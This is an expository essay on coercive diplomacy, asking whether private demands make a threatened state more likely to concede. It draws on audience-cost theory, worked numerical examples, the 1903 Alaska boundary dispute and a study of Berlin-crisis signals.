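# Private demands and quiet concessions: does secrecy make a coerced state more likely to comply?

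## What it costs a government to give in to a threat

Governments often try to change one another's behaviour by threatening harm. One state (the coercer) makes a demand of another (the target) and threatens it with harm such as an air strike, a blockade or an embargo if it refuses. The coercer can make the demand openly in a speech, usually with a deadline (a public ultimatum), or send a message that neither the target's population nor other governments can observe (a private demand). According to one argument in the study of diplomacy, private demands work more often. A leader who would refuse a public ultimatum may accept the same terms from an envoy, because nobody at home will see the leader give way.

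If that is right, it should matter most where the target's government has taught its people to be proud of what is at stake, such as a disputed island, a nuclear program or a national AI effort. The argument is plausible, but it has several parts, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means threatening a state to keep it from starting something, for example by threatening war if it crosses a border. Compellence means threatening a state to make it stop or undo something it is already doing, for example by threatening war unless it pulls back its troops. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

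Schelling explained the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters, since the other driver now decides whether there will be a collision. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way has a harder job, and must come at it so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash. Compellence also requires more detail, because a coercer who orders a target to go back, rather than to stay where it is, must specify how far and by when. The target also needs a believable assurance that if it moves back a mile, the coercer will not demand a second one.

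The case for private demands rests on a further difference between deterrence and compellence. A state that gives in to deterrence does nothing, and it can always give an innocent reason for doing nothing. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from seizing Quemoy, a small island held by the rival government on Taiwan. It could keep promising to take the island when it chose. A state that gives in to compellence has to act while others are watching to see whether it will. Schelling pointed out that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union could hardly claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

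The same act can be more or less damaging to a government, depending on why people think it acted. After Fidel Castro cut off the water to the American naval base at Guantanamo, leaving would have been a conspicuous act of submission. If an earthquake had cut it off instead, Schelling thought, the Americans might have decided that supplying the base by tanker was uneconomical and left without embarrassment. A compellent threat therefore partly works against itself, because it gives the target a reason to comply but also makes compliance humiliating. Schelling saw this in the American bombing of North Vietnam, which could make Hanoi more eager to reduce its support for the insurgents in the South but also make doing so more damaging.

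Schelling suggested that a target can comply with less embarrassment if the coercer communicates its demands "more privately and noncommittally" or leaves them vague. In 1965, journalists were complaining that President Johnson had not made clear what he wanted from North Vietnam. Schelling replied that if every European reporter had known the exact terms, any compliance would have been fully public. He offered this as a possibility, and he did not know what the administration had told Hanoi in private. He also noted that a coercer sometimes wants the target to be humiliated. He thought President Kennedy undoubtedly wanted the Soviet retreat from Cuba to be conspicuous.

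Compellence fails more often than it works. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another under threat of force. The target complied in full in 41.4% of them. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss 2025) puts the historical success rate at 35%. Superior strength does not seem to help much. In Sechser's data, coercers that outspent the target militarily won full compliance 36.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for those that did not. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the cases, and strong states may take on harder ones, but it suggests that the size of the threatened punishment is only part of what a target weighs.

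Sechser lists four explanations that scholars have offered for why compellence is hard. The coercer has to make the first move, which makes the threat less believable. Yielding invites further demands. It also inflicts what the political scientist Robert Art calls "pain and humiliation". Finally, people dislike losing what they already hold. Privacy addresses the humiliation, but it does little to prevent further demands, since the coercer knows that the target gave way even though other states may not. Privacy also does not remove the loss, and it may well make the threat even less believable.

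### Audience costs

Scholars usually analyze publicity in a crisis through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down in front of an audience. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built the model that most later work starts from. In it, two states dispute a prize. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, and the crisis ends when one attacks or backs down. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

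Suppose that war would set either side back 10 units, and that each week of public confrontation adds 2 units to the first government's audience costs (its penalty for backing down) and 1 unit to the second's. After five weeks the first government would rather fight than retreat. The second does not reach that point until week ten. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, works through this case and finds that when both governments know these figures, the second concedes at the start. It gains nothing by waiting because it can see that its opponent will soon be unable to retreat. In Fearon's full model, neither side knows how damaging the other would find a war. A government that lets its audience costs grow therefore conveys something about its resolve, meaning its willingness to carry out a threat or to bear the consequences of resisting one.

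Most discussion of audience costs concerns the coercer. A president who threatens war on television and then does nothing looks weak or foolish, so a televised threat is more believable than a private one. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, uses a simple version of this account that shows how one-sided it can be. Leader A makes a challenge, and Leader B concedes or resists. If B resists, A must fight or back down, and backing down brings a reaction from A's own public. If B concedes, B loses only the prize, because this version leaves out B's voters, newspapers and cabinet rivals.

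Fearon's model is more symmetrical, because either side can back down and either side incurs an audience cost if it does. In the usual version, this cost starts at zero and rises with time, so a target that gives in on the first day loses only the prize, while one that stands firm for two months and then gives in also incurs a large audience cost. The case for privacy needs a different assumption, that giving in to an open threat carries a cost from the first day because the target is yielding to a threat.

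*Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, by Slantchev, reduces Fearon's original theory to five premises. The fifth is that trying to coerce an opponent does not raise the opponent's cost of conceding. Some of Fearon's own evidence fits poorly with this premise. In 1755 the British moved troops publicly, which made it harder for the French, as well as the British, to back down.

According to Fearon, a public punishes a leader for yielding because domestic opponents deplore the country's loss of "credibility, face, or honor". This explanation fits the target of a threat about as well as the state making it. Slantchev adds that the public may grow more belligerent as a crisis goes on, so a leader who then makes concessions is acting against what people have come to want. The public could therefore punish a target's leader who had never broken a promise or threatened anybody.

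In some historical cases, the target of a threat seems to have suffered at home for giving in. In 1878 Britain threatened war unless Russia moderated its terms after defeating Turkey. Russia gave ground at the Congress of Berlin, and the blame for the humiliation ruined the career of its ambassador, Shuvalov. The German government suffered heavily at home in 1911, when it seemed willing to accept a humiliating defeat over Morocco. The German case is less clear, because Germany had first issued threats of its own and stirred up its own nationalists. A state in a public crisis is often both coercer and target, so it can be hard to tell whether its people are punishing it for giving in to a threat or for backing down from its own.

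### Four things that can be secret

Governments can hide at least four separate things in a crisis: the demand, the threat behind it, the concession, and anything the coercer gives in return. A crisis can therefore be partly secret, though people speak of "secret diplomacy" as if it were either secret or open.

AKfeature of coercion is that the demand can be public while the concession is secret, or the reverse. For example, a large state's president might demand on television that a smaller neighbour shut down a radar station by a set deadline. The neighbour's prime minister refuses, to applause, but technicians switch the radar off the night before the deadline. The large state confirms this by satellite and lets the deadline pass. Alternatively, an envoy might make the demand privately, and nobody else hears of it. A month later the prime minister announces that the station will close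 because the equipment is old and repairs are too expensive.

Both versions count as quiet concessions, meaning compliance that the target's public does not see or does not recognise as yielding to a threat. In the second version, the government acts openly but hides its motive behind a cover story about old equipment. The distinction matters in practice because a government can give an innocent reason for many things that it could never physically conceal.

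The Cuban missile crisis was partly public and partly secret. Kennedy's demand and the naval quarantine of Cuba were public, but Attorney General Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit American threat in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet withdrawal was plain to everyone, but part of what the United States gave in return was secret. It agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and officials of the Kennedy administration refused to acknowledge the trade for twenty-five years, as Pauly (2025) recounts in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. The secrecy protected the coercer from looking as if it had yielded, though in 1966 Schelling was already describing a widespread suspicion of a bargain over Turkey.

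Pauly, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, doubts that the secret missile trade was necessary. On this view, Khrushchev would have settled for Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba, which was an assurance rather than a secret concession. If so, the trade is weak evidence that secrecy makes a state more likely to comply.

### The argument in steps

Put as a chain, the case for private demands runs as follows.

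1. A government that visibly yields to a foreign threat pays for it at home, and the price is high enough to make it refuse terms it would otherwise accept.
2. If the demand, the threat and the real reason for complying stay private, the government escapes that price.
3. The target still believes the threat, although the coercer has made it where no audience can hold the coercer to it.
4. The target expects the secret to hold, both during the crisis and afterwards.
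5. A target is therefore more likely to comply with a private demand than with the same demand in a public ultimatum.

Even if the first step is true, it may not matter much. In Pauly's reading of the Iraqi and Libyan cases, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi worried less about a reputation for being coercible than that admitting to hidden weapons work would give their enemies new reasons to punish them. Keeping a concession secret from their own people would not have eased that fear.

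The second step depends on who the audience is. Tomz and three students asked British members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down from a threat. Of those asked, 46% chose the democrat, but 32% chose the dictator. Some of them reasoned that a dictator depends on a strongman image, and that visible weakness encourages military challengers. The question was about leaders who don't carry out their own threats, but the reasoning also applies to a dictator who yields to someone else's. Generals and senior officials are the people most likely to know about a private demand, so keeping it out of the newspapers may do little to protect a leader who is most at risk from them.

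India's border dispute with China shows why the fourth step matters. Prime Minister Nehru kept the negotiations secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused the concessions China wanted and adopted a more aggressive policy on the frontier. China attacked in 1962. Slantchev thinks the two governments might have settled the dispute peacefully in private. That can't be tested, but the case suggests that a leader whose secret negotiations are exposed partway through can have less room to compromise than before.

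The fifth step is a comparison that depends heavily on the words "the same demand", because coercers choose whether to make a demand privately or publicly. If they keep the easy cases private and go public when private talks have already failed, this selection effect will give private demands the better record even if privacy does nothing.

Steps two and three also have opposing effects. Secrecy protects the target's leader from domestic punishment for giving in, but it lets the coercer drop the threat without being punished at home, and a target that knows this has less reason to comply. Whether privacy helps on balance depends on which effect is larger. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modeled both leaders as facing domestic audiences and found that a private threat of limited credibility can compel a target as effectively as a fully credible public one.

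## How privacy changes the target's calculation

In Kurizaki's account, privacy helps by making it less damaging for the target to give in, which can spare both sides an unnecessary war. Kurizaki does not assume that private threats are convincing, and even writes of secrecy's "informational inefficacy".

According to *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of research on how states communicate in conflicts, a private threat does not make the target think the coercer is more likely to follow through, but it does not convince the target that the coercer is bluffing either. A bluffing government has reason to threaten privately because backing down from an open threat would hurt it. A serious government also has reason to do so if the target would lose face by yielding to an open threat and might therefore refuse, so the target can't infer from privacy alone that the coercer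 is bluffing.

Fearon argued in 1997 that a leader who is really willing to fight should make the most explicit public threat possible, because such a leader will never face the audience cost of backing down. Yet leaders often hedge, and Trager thinks it is unclear how theories of crisis bargaining should account for this. Kurizaki's reasoning suggests that leaders may hedge because an explicit public threat, even if it does a determined coercer no harm, makes conceding more damaging for the target.

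### A worked example

The following game is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not Kurizaki's own model. Take again the large state that wants its smaller neighbour to shut down a radar station, and suppose that it threatens an embargo. Events run in this order:

1. The coercer knows whether it is resolved, meaning that it would really impose the embargo. The target does not know.
2. The coercer makes its demand publicly or privately.
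3. The target concedes or resists.
4. If the target resists, a resolved coercer imposes the embargo and a bluffing coercer drops the matter. A bluffer that went public pays an audience cost, and one that stayed private pays nothing.

Let w be the target's loss from the embargo, c the loss from giving up the radar, and a the extra punishment that the target's leader suffers at home for yielding in view. Let p be the target's belief that the threat is real, as a probability. Resisting costs the target p × w on average. Conceding costs c in private and c + a in public. The target therefore concedes to a private demand when

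p × w > c

and to a public ultimatum when

p × w > c + a.

When w is 10 and c is 4, the target will concede in private if it puts the chance of an embargo above 0.4. If only resolved coercers make public threats, the target is certain that a public threat is real (p = 1). A private threat leaves p at the prior, which is the target's belief before it heard the threat.

With a prior of 0.5 and a = 3, the target concedes whether the threat is private or public. In private, resisting carries an expected loss of 5 and conceding a loss of 4, so the target concedes even though it only half believes the threat. In public, the loss is 10 from resisting and 7 from conceding.

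If a rises to 7, perhaps because the government has spent years telling its people that the radar station is a symbol of independence, the leader would lose 11 by conceding in public, which is more than the loss from the embargo. The leader would then refuse even if the embargo were certain. Making the threat more believable wouldn't help the coercer, because p would have to reach 1.1 and a probability can't exceed 1. In private, the leader still faces an expected loss of 5 from refusing and a loss of 4 from conceding, so the private demand succeeds.

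Public pressure works better than private pressure when the target starts out sceptical. With a prior of 0.3 and a = 3, the target expects to lose only 3 by resisting a private demand and 4 by conceding, so it resists. A public ultimatum removes its doubts, and it concedes because it would now lose 10 by resisting and only 7 by conceding.

| | Mild punishment for yielding (a = 3) | Severe punishment for yielding (a = 7) |
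| --- | --- | --- |
| Target half believes the coercer (prior 0.5) | Both channels work | Only the private demand works |
| Target doubts the coercer (prior 0.3) | Only the public ultimatum works | Neither works |

A coercer often won't know how much the target values the radar, so it also matters how much pressure each channel exerts. Going private takes a off the cost of conceding. It also takes something off the expected cost of resisting, namely w multiplied by the drop in p. The private demand therefore presses harder when

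a > (public p − private p) × w.

If w is 10 and the target's belief is 1 for a public demand and 0.5 for a private one, a private demand succeeds when the target values the radar at less than 5. A public demand succeeds when that value is below 7 if a is 3, or below 3 if a is 7. The public and private limits are equal when a is 5.

If the coercer doubles the threat, so that w is 20, the same loss of credibility weakens the threat by 10 rather than 5. By the inequality, the target's humiliation would then have to be twice as large for privacy to help the coercer. This assumes that a stays the same as the threat grows, which it might not. A public could forgive a leader for giving in to an overwhelming threat, or it could find the surrender more shameful.

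### Which assumptions drive the result

The assumption that only resolved coercers go public holds only if the target sometimes resists. If the target always gave in to public ultimatums, bluffers would issue them too, because they would collect the concession and never incur the audience cost of backing down. Suppose a bluffer gains 4 from a concession and loses 12 by backing down in public. It will stay silent only if it expects the target to resist at least a quarter of the time, since at that rate its expected gain (0.75 × 4) equals its expected loss (0.25 × 12). Trager similarly argues that diplomatic threats convey nothing when the adversary is too likely to comply.

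So a fully credible public threat comes with a real chance that the target refuses and the coercer follows through. If some bluffers do go public, the threat is less than fully credible. In the example with a = 3, the public ultimatum fails once the target's belief in it drops below 0.7.

The other assumption about beliefs, that a private threat leaves p at the prior, holds only if resolved coercers use the private channel as readily as bluffers do. Suppose that half of all coercers are resolved and that every bluffer stays private. If more than a third of the resolved coercers go public, bluffers outnumber resolved coercers in private by more than three to two. The target then puts the probability that a private threat is genuine below 0.4 and no longer complies.

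The coercer's incentive to go public depends on a, which measures how humiliating it would be for the target to yield in public. When a is 7, a resolved coercer has no reason to go public, because the target would refuse. When a is 3, the coercer can win the concession publicly or privately, so a small benefit such as applause at home might lead it to go public. In this simple setting, the credibility of private threats is most secure when yielding in public would be most humiliating, which is also when the coercer most needs them.

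The example also assumes that a target that yields privately avoids all of a, but any chance of a leak restores part of it. And it treats c as fixed, although a target that fears further demands will expect to lose more than the radar station. If that fear raises c from 4 to 6, the target will concede in private only if p exceeds 0.6, so a prior of 0.5 is no longer enough.

So far, a has been only a punishment for giving in. A leader who publicly defies a foreign threat may also become more popular, at least until the embargo begins. If a is 3 and public defiance is worth 4 to the leader, resisting a certain embargo leaves the leader worse off by 6 and conceding by 7, so the ultimatum fails. But voters who have heard the threat themselves may understand why the government gave in. In that case, a could be close to zero and the coercer would have little reason to prefer privacy.

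### The Alaska boundary dispute

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with a dispute between the United States and Britain over the Alaska panhandle, the strip of coast that runs south alongside British Columbia. Britain and Russia had described the boundary in an 1825 treaty, and the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute*, Washington at first refused a Canadian request to survey the boundary because it thought the land too marginal to justify the expense. The land became more important with the Klondike gold rush of 1897, when Canada wanted a direct route from the gold fields to the Pacific and the United States wanted to keep the territory in between. A joint commission failed to settle the dispute in 1898–99.

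Britain was the formal target of American pressure because it still conducted Canada's foreign relations. The United Nations' *The Alaska Boundary Case*, which reprints the award, gives 24 January 1903 as the date on which Britain and the United States agreed to arbitrate. Three American politicians, Elihu Root, Henry Cabot Lodge and George Turner, sat on the tribunal for the United States. Two Canadians, Louis-Amable Jetté and Allen Aylesworth, and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone, sat for Britain. If the three Americans and two Canadians voted for their own countries, Alverstone could produce an American victory or a three–three tie, but not a Canadian victory.

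In a letter of 26 September 1903 to Henry White, an American diplomat in London, President Theodore Roosevelt wrote that a deadlock would be worse for the Canadians and the English than for the United States. He threatened to respond to a deadlock by treating the disputed territory as American and forbidding all further negotiation. The Theodore Roosevelt Center summarises this letter on its catalogue page for the *Telegram from John Hay to Joseph Hodges Choate*. The letter does not prove that the British heard the threat, although White was well placed to pass it on. DBNL's *Oplossing Alaska-conflict*, a Dutch chronicle entry, mentions strong pressure and threats from Roosevelt in connection with the British judge.

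The tribunal announced its award on 20 October. The boundary ran so far inland that the United States kept an unbroken strip of land between Canada and the sea. The concession was therefore public. Only the threat was private, so the British government could explain the outcome as a judge's interpretation of a treaty, and no minister in London had to say that Britain had given way to Roosevelt. Roosevelt seems to have thought that publicity could cause trouble in England, since he complained to White that some ugly articles by Canadians might influence English opinion.

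The arrangement did not shield anyone from the Canadian public. Both Canadian members refused to join the award and published a protest. History Weblog's *Diplomatic victory for USA* (2020) reprints it in a lecture by John W. Foster, the American agent. They wrote that the tribunal had accepted Canada's argument that the mountains described in the treaty existed, but had then chosen a row so far from the coast that the Americans received nearly all the disputed land. They did not consider this finding, or the one about the islands at the entrance to the Portland Canal, to be "a judicial one". Alverstone said that replying was beneath his dignity. He had already dropped a plan to announce the decision at a public meeting, because of the Canadians' attitude. Roosevelt called the award "the greatest diplomatic victory of our times".

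Many Canadians half remember a popular version of the story from high school, which the Hudson Institute describes as one in which Roosevelt's America behaved like a bully to get its way. Canadians could form that view without seeing Roosevelt's letters, because they knew the result and that two members had refused to sign it.

How well the case fits the theory depends on which audience one considers. Canadians felt humiliated, but they could not vote the British government out of office. British voters could, but the land at stake was a remote strip of coast on another continent. For British ministers, c was probably small, and a may have been small too. If so, the dispute belongs in the part of the table where both channels work, and Britain might have given way to an open ultimatum as well. But an ultimatum might instead have turned a minor boundary question into a test of imperial honour,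 greatly increasing a. The case supports Kurizaki's argument only if this second reading is right, and the events of 1903 cannot confirm it, because Roosevelt never issued a public ultimatum.

Alverstone may also have voted as he did because he found the American reading of the treaty more convincing. Historians have generally thought the Canadian case weak, in which case the threat would explain little about his vote. Dumonceaux (2024), in *Borderlands and Diplomacy*, examines the written arguments and the local negotiations during the gold rush and finds Canada's position stronger and more coherent than its reputation, though Canadian officials had complicated it by agreeing to practical local measures such as a temporary border. But Dumonceaux also challenges the view that Britain sacrificed Canada to please the United States. The boundary dispute shows that a public and apparently legal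 concession can follow a private threat, but it is weak evidence that privacy made the difference.

### Later models

Özyurt gives a reason to doubt that an audience always helps the government that faces it. In this model, each government may be stubborn and never back down, or flexible, in which case it may bluff for a while and then quit. The only other difference between the two governments is that one's audience costs rise faster. That government will keep bluffing only if it thinks its opponent is likely to quit soon. In equilibrium, the government whose audience costs rise more slowly therefore quits at a higher rate. If it has still not quit after a few weeks, its opponent has good reason to think it stubborn, so it acquires a reputation for resolve faster than its opponent does.

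The government less exposed to its public has the advantage when the odds that a government is stubborn are higher than the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and war costs 10, a ratio of 0.4. If each government has a 30% chance of being stubborn, the odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43, and exposure is a handicap. If the chance is 20%, the odds are 0.25, and exposure helps. Both governments are in a public crisis in this model, so it does not directly compare public and private threats. But it suggests that a coercer with a reputation for toughness and a modest demand may gain little from an audience, even without considering the target's embarrassment.

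Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, identifies disputes in which changing the audience costs cannot guarantee peace. Two states must divide a prize worth 1, and each is uncertain how well the other would do in a war. A mediator looks for a settlement that rules out war. Because the mediator can't punish exaggeration by letting the states fight, each leader will make whatever claims bring the best terms. The settlement must therefore satisfy the strongest leader each side might have. If the strongest possible coercer expects to get 0.6 from a war and the strongest possible target expects 0.5, the total is 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. (Liu's full condition also gives weight to what ordinary citizens would get.) No pattern of audience costs can then guarantee peace, so privacy can't guarantee it by removing those costs. Liu's result leaves open whether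 privacy could make war less likely.

The choice between public and private is also less stark in practice than in these games. *Untying Hands After Public Threats* notes that complete secrecy is rare, and models a leader who chooses how much public attention to draw to an existing threat. In the radar example, a coercer might brief a few of its own legislators. If that raised the target's belief to 0.9 while exposing the target's leader to a punishment of only 2, the leader would lose 9 by resisting and 6 by conceding. This margin of 3 in favor of conceding is larger than the private demand's margin of 1, whereas a fully public ultimatum fails because the punishment, a, is 7. But a coercer may not be able to inform its own audience without also informing the target's.

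A private channel also has to carry assurances. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model reassurance rather than threats. Members of two groups meet repeatedly and simultaneously choose peace or conflict. Some groups are hostile and always choose conflict. The others prefer peace but choose it only if they are confident enough that the opponent will too. Each person remembers one earlier encounter, possibly wrongly. Before acting, the older person can send a private message of reassurance, which has to require a sacrifice because hostile groups would otherwise send it too.

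Suppose mutual peace is worth 1 to each side, mutual conflict 0, attacking a peaceful opponent 0.5, and being the victim of such an attack -1. A non-hostile person will then choose peace only if the chance that the opponent does so is above two-thirds. Without messages, someone who remembers an attack always attacks at the next meeting, even if both groups would have preferred peace. Now suppose that sending a message reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3, that people with such memories send it 60% of the time, and that they think there is a 40% chance the other group is hostile. By Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's formulas, a non-hostile recipient responds peacefully 75% of the time, and the risk of conflict between two non-hostile groups falls from 100% to 55%. This works only if the reduction in the sender's payoff is fairly large. With these figures, if it were less than 0.2, the sender would attack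 anyway after sending the message.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a small chance that the message and its result become public. Both groups can then settle into permanent peace if the public learns of a reassurance that worked, or into permanent distrust if it learns of one that failed. The same conditions allow either outcome, so the model cannot predict which will occur. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better where audiences will rally around a single success, and back channels are better elsewhere.

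They also argue that private messages do not affect how long a conflict lasts once it has begun, but that leaked failures prolong it. The first claim is doubtful because their proof assumes that conflicts between non-hostile groups begin only when messages are cheap. Such conflicts also begin when messages are expensive and nobody sends one. An expensive message that can prevent a conflict could presumably also end one.

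In Kurizaki's model, a private threat does not change the target's belief. Trager's review describes his 2013 model, in which the size of a demand can change that belief even if nobody else hears it. Demanding everything reduces a coercer's chance of getting half without a fight. A coercer that would be content with half therefore has reason not to demand everything, so the target learns something from such a demand. In the radar example, a private demand could then succeed even when the prior is only 0.3, if it raises the target's belief above 0.4, the point at which the target will concede. But conceding to a larger demand is also worse for the target. If the coercer asks for a second station and c rises to 6, the target's belief has to pass 0.6.

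## Why a target would believe a threat nobody else hears

In the radar example, the private demand worked only if the target already thought there was a fair chance of an embargo. Many theorists would expect the target to be sceptical, because a government that does not intend to act can make a private threat as easily as one that does. A private threat can convince the target that action is more likely only if at least some governments that would not carry it out prefer to say nothing.

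*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses job applicants to illustrate when words alone can be believed. An employer filling a well-paid post can't just trust applicants who say they are experienced. But if the well-paid post is for a pilot and the badly paid one is for a steward, a novice has good reason to be honest, because a novice who gets the pilot's job may crash the plane. Telling the lie does the applicant no harm in either case, but the would-be pilot suffers if the employer believes it.

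### A reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models diplomacy as "cheap talk" (statements that carry no penalty in themselves) between states that deal with each other repeatedly. A government cares a great deal about some disputes and very little about others. If another state catches it bluffing, it will be less believable for a while and have more trouble getting what it wants. It therefore has a reason to let minor disputes go and save its credibility for those it cares about. Because governments sometimes do this, a target has grounds to take seriously a threat from a government with an honest record.

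An invented example shows when concern for its reputation would stop a coercer from bluffing. Suppose a successful bluff is worth 4 to the coercer and the target gives in 60% of the time, so bluffing gains 2.4 on average. In the other 40% of cases the target refuses, the coercer does nothing, and the target stops believing it. If three later disputes lie ahead, and being believed would have been worth 3 in each, the average loss is 3.6 and the coercer does better not to bluff. If only one such dispute lies ahead, the average loss is 1.2 and bluffing is worthwhile. Reputation should therefore restrain long-standing rivals more than governments that rarely deal with each other, and it may not restrain a leader who is about to leave office.

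Secrecy weakens this restraint on bluffing somewhat, because only the target knows for certain when a private bluff has failed, while every government can see a public one fail. But a state that bluffs in private still damages its reputation with the government it is most likely to threaten again.

Scholars disagree about how much leaders judge one another by past honesty. Trager thinks the historical record shows that reputations for honesty have mattered, but also describes a private warning that worked without one.

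### The damage a threat does to a relationship

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The German public did not hear this, and the wording was too noncommittal for anyone to accuse Germany of bluffing later. Yet the reply disturbed the Tsar for days. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria because of the warning from Bismarck, the German chancellor.

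Trager argues that Germany took a risk by answering as it did. An offended Russia might have allied itself with France, which Germany had defeated in a war a few years earlier. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have run that risk, so the Russians could infer that this one cared a good deal.

Trager builds this into a model with three stages. First, the coercer makes a threat or stays silent, and neither choice directly harms it. The target then decides whether to defy the coercer and whether to prepare for a conflict, for example by arming or finding allies. Finally, each side decides whether to go to war. Preparation may improve the target's chances in a war, so a threat can leave the coercer worse off than silence, even if the coercer later backs down.

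Suppose the large state in the radar example expects its neighbour to give in to a threat 60% of the time. Otherwise the neighbour will sign a defence pact with the large state's main rival, a loss of 6 for the large state. Threatening is then worthwhile only if the large state values closing the station at more than 4, where the expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6). A government that cares less than this will stay silent. When the neighbour hears the threat, it learns that the station matters to the large state and that an embargo is therefore more likely.

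This works the same way whether the threat is public or private. It gives a target reason to believe some private threats, but no reason to believe them more than public ones.

A target can also believe a threat and still not comply. In November 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. On Trager's account, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it found the American threats credible. In June 1961 Kennedy and Khrushchev each threatened war over Berlin at a private meeting. Khrushchev responded by approving most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources elsewhere, and Kennedy began to take a nuclear first strike more seriously. A coercer that foresees such reactions may hide its resolve to catch the target unprepared. In Trager's model, this can lead to a war that the target would have conceded to avoid if it had known how determined the coercer was.

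*Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) discusses a later book in which Trager develops these ideas. One reviewer, Brian Rathbun, asks why a purely calculating target would damage the wider relationship. If the United States puts tariffs on Chinese steel, China may stop helping with North Korea, but it then loses the benefits of that cooperation too. Rathbun thinks the mechanism works because leaders are often spiteful. Trager replies with the example of a state that faces war unless it gives up its nuclear weapons program. If its leaders won't comply, they have practical reasons to look for a protector or strike first, whether or not they are angry. Trager's answer is convincing for demands that affect a state's security, but less so for minor ones, which give the target little reason to change its alliances.

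According to the same discussion, threats from weaker adversaries conveyed more information in Trager's historical data, because a weak state risks more by making them. A powerful state that threatens a small one in private may have little to fear from its reaction, so the small state learns less from the threat.

Anger may also make a coercer more likely to carry out its own threat. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model people whose anger depends on what they had expected to happen. In their experiment, only one group of players could send messages, and the results supported the theory that a message can commit its sender to a costly punishment. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had people play a game for money in which a defender tries to keep a rival from entering. Costless threats deterred rivals in the early rounds, and defenders who had made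 threats became more eager to fight. Both experiments tested deterrence, though, which is generally easier than compellence.

### The size of the demand

A large demand can also convey resolve, because the coercer gives up the chance of an easier compromise by making it. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, gives an example from 1859, when Austria demanded that the Italian kingdom of Piedmont demobilise its army. Austria refused a proposal to pull its own troops back from the border in return. Lord Loftus, the British ambassador, learned of the refusal through private channels and concluded that Austria would never accept such a deal.

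This inference holds under two conditions. The compromise must be worth something to the coercer, since otherwise the coercer gives up nothing by refusing it. The target must also be less likely to accept the large demand than the small one, even if it believes the threat. If targets accepted whatever a credible coercer asked for, every coercer would ask for everything, and the target would learn nothing from a large demand.

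The second condition limits how useful this mechanism is for compellence, because a coercer gains credibility by asking for something the target will probably refuse. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days. The United States insisted on seven, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon much of its equipment. American officials privately told Soviet mediators that they would not accept the slower timetable. Trager argues Iraq could infer from this that the United States was highly resolved. Iraq still rejected the seven-day timetable, and the ground war followed.

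A coercer that asks for less may look weaker. When a target is unlikely to concede everything, governments that would fight for a compromise and governments that would not fight at all both have reason to ask for the compromise. For example, if a coercer tries to spare a target's pride by privately asking it only to slow a program down, the target might suspect that the coercer would accept getting nothing.

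Marcus Holmes, another reviewer in the roundtable by Maddux and colleagues, points out that these signals concern what a state will do in the next few days or months. A target years away from finishing a nuclear program may believe the coercer is serious today and still expect it to lose interest.

### Noise and the Berlin crisis

None of these mechanisms makes a private threat more believable than a public one. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, argue that private threats can have an advantage because they are easier to interpret, since the recipient knows whom they are for. Officials receive far more information than they can absorb, and public statements are especially hard to read because they are meant for several audiences. In October 1973 President Nixon put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to the Soviet Union, but many Soviet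 leaders concluded that he was trying to distract Americans from Watergate.

Katagiri and Min tested this on the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, in which the Soviet Union demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin and threatened to cut off their access to it. They collected three sets of documents:

- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats, for what Soviet officials said in private;
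- 10,715 translations of public statements and broadcasts;
- 3,726 White House documents, for what American leaders made of it all.

Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word passages and classified about 1,900 by hand, by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force or, in the White House papers, concern about it. A statistical model trained on these examples then scored every passage from 0 to 1. In one passage that scored 0.887, Ambassador Dobrynin complained in confidence that American soldiers had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards, and warned that such an incident could lead to an armed clash. Katagiri and Min also counted 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports, such as the building of the Berlin Wall. Of these, 81 involved stopping or detaining military convoys or transports.

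Senior Soviet officials were more consistent in private than in public, as the theory predicts. The variance of their scores was 0.019 in private and 0.029 in public. Outside the most dangerous months of 1961, they were also more threatening in private, with an average score of 0.46 against 0.31 in public.

The White House produced about 2.5 documents a week that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. Katagiri and Min estimated how much that number rose, in the long run, after one additional signal of each kind:

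| One additional signal | Rise in worried White House documents |
| --- | --- |
| Private threat by a senior official | 5–8% |
| Public threat by a senior official | 2–3% |
| Hostile act | 12–15% |

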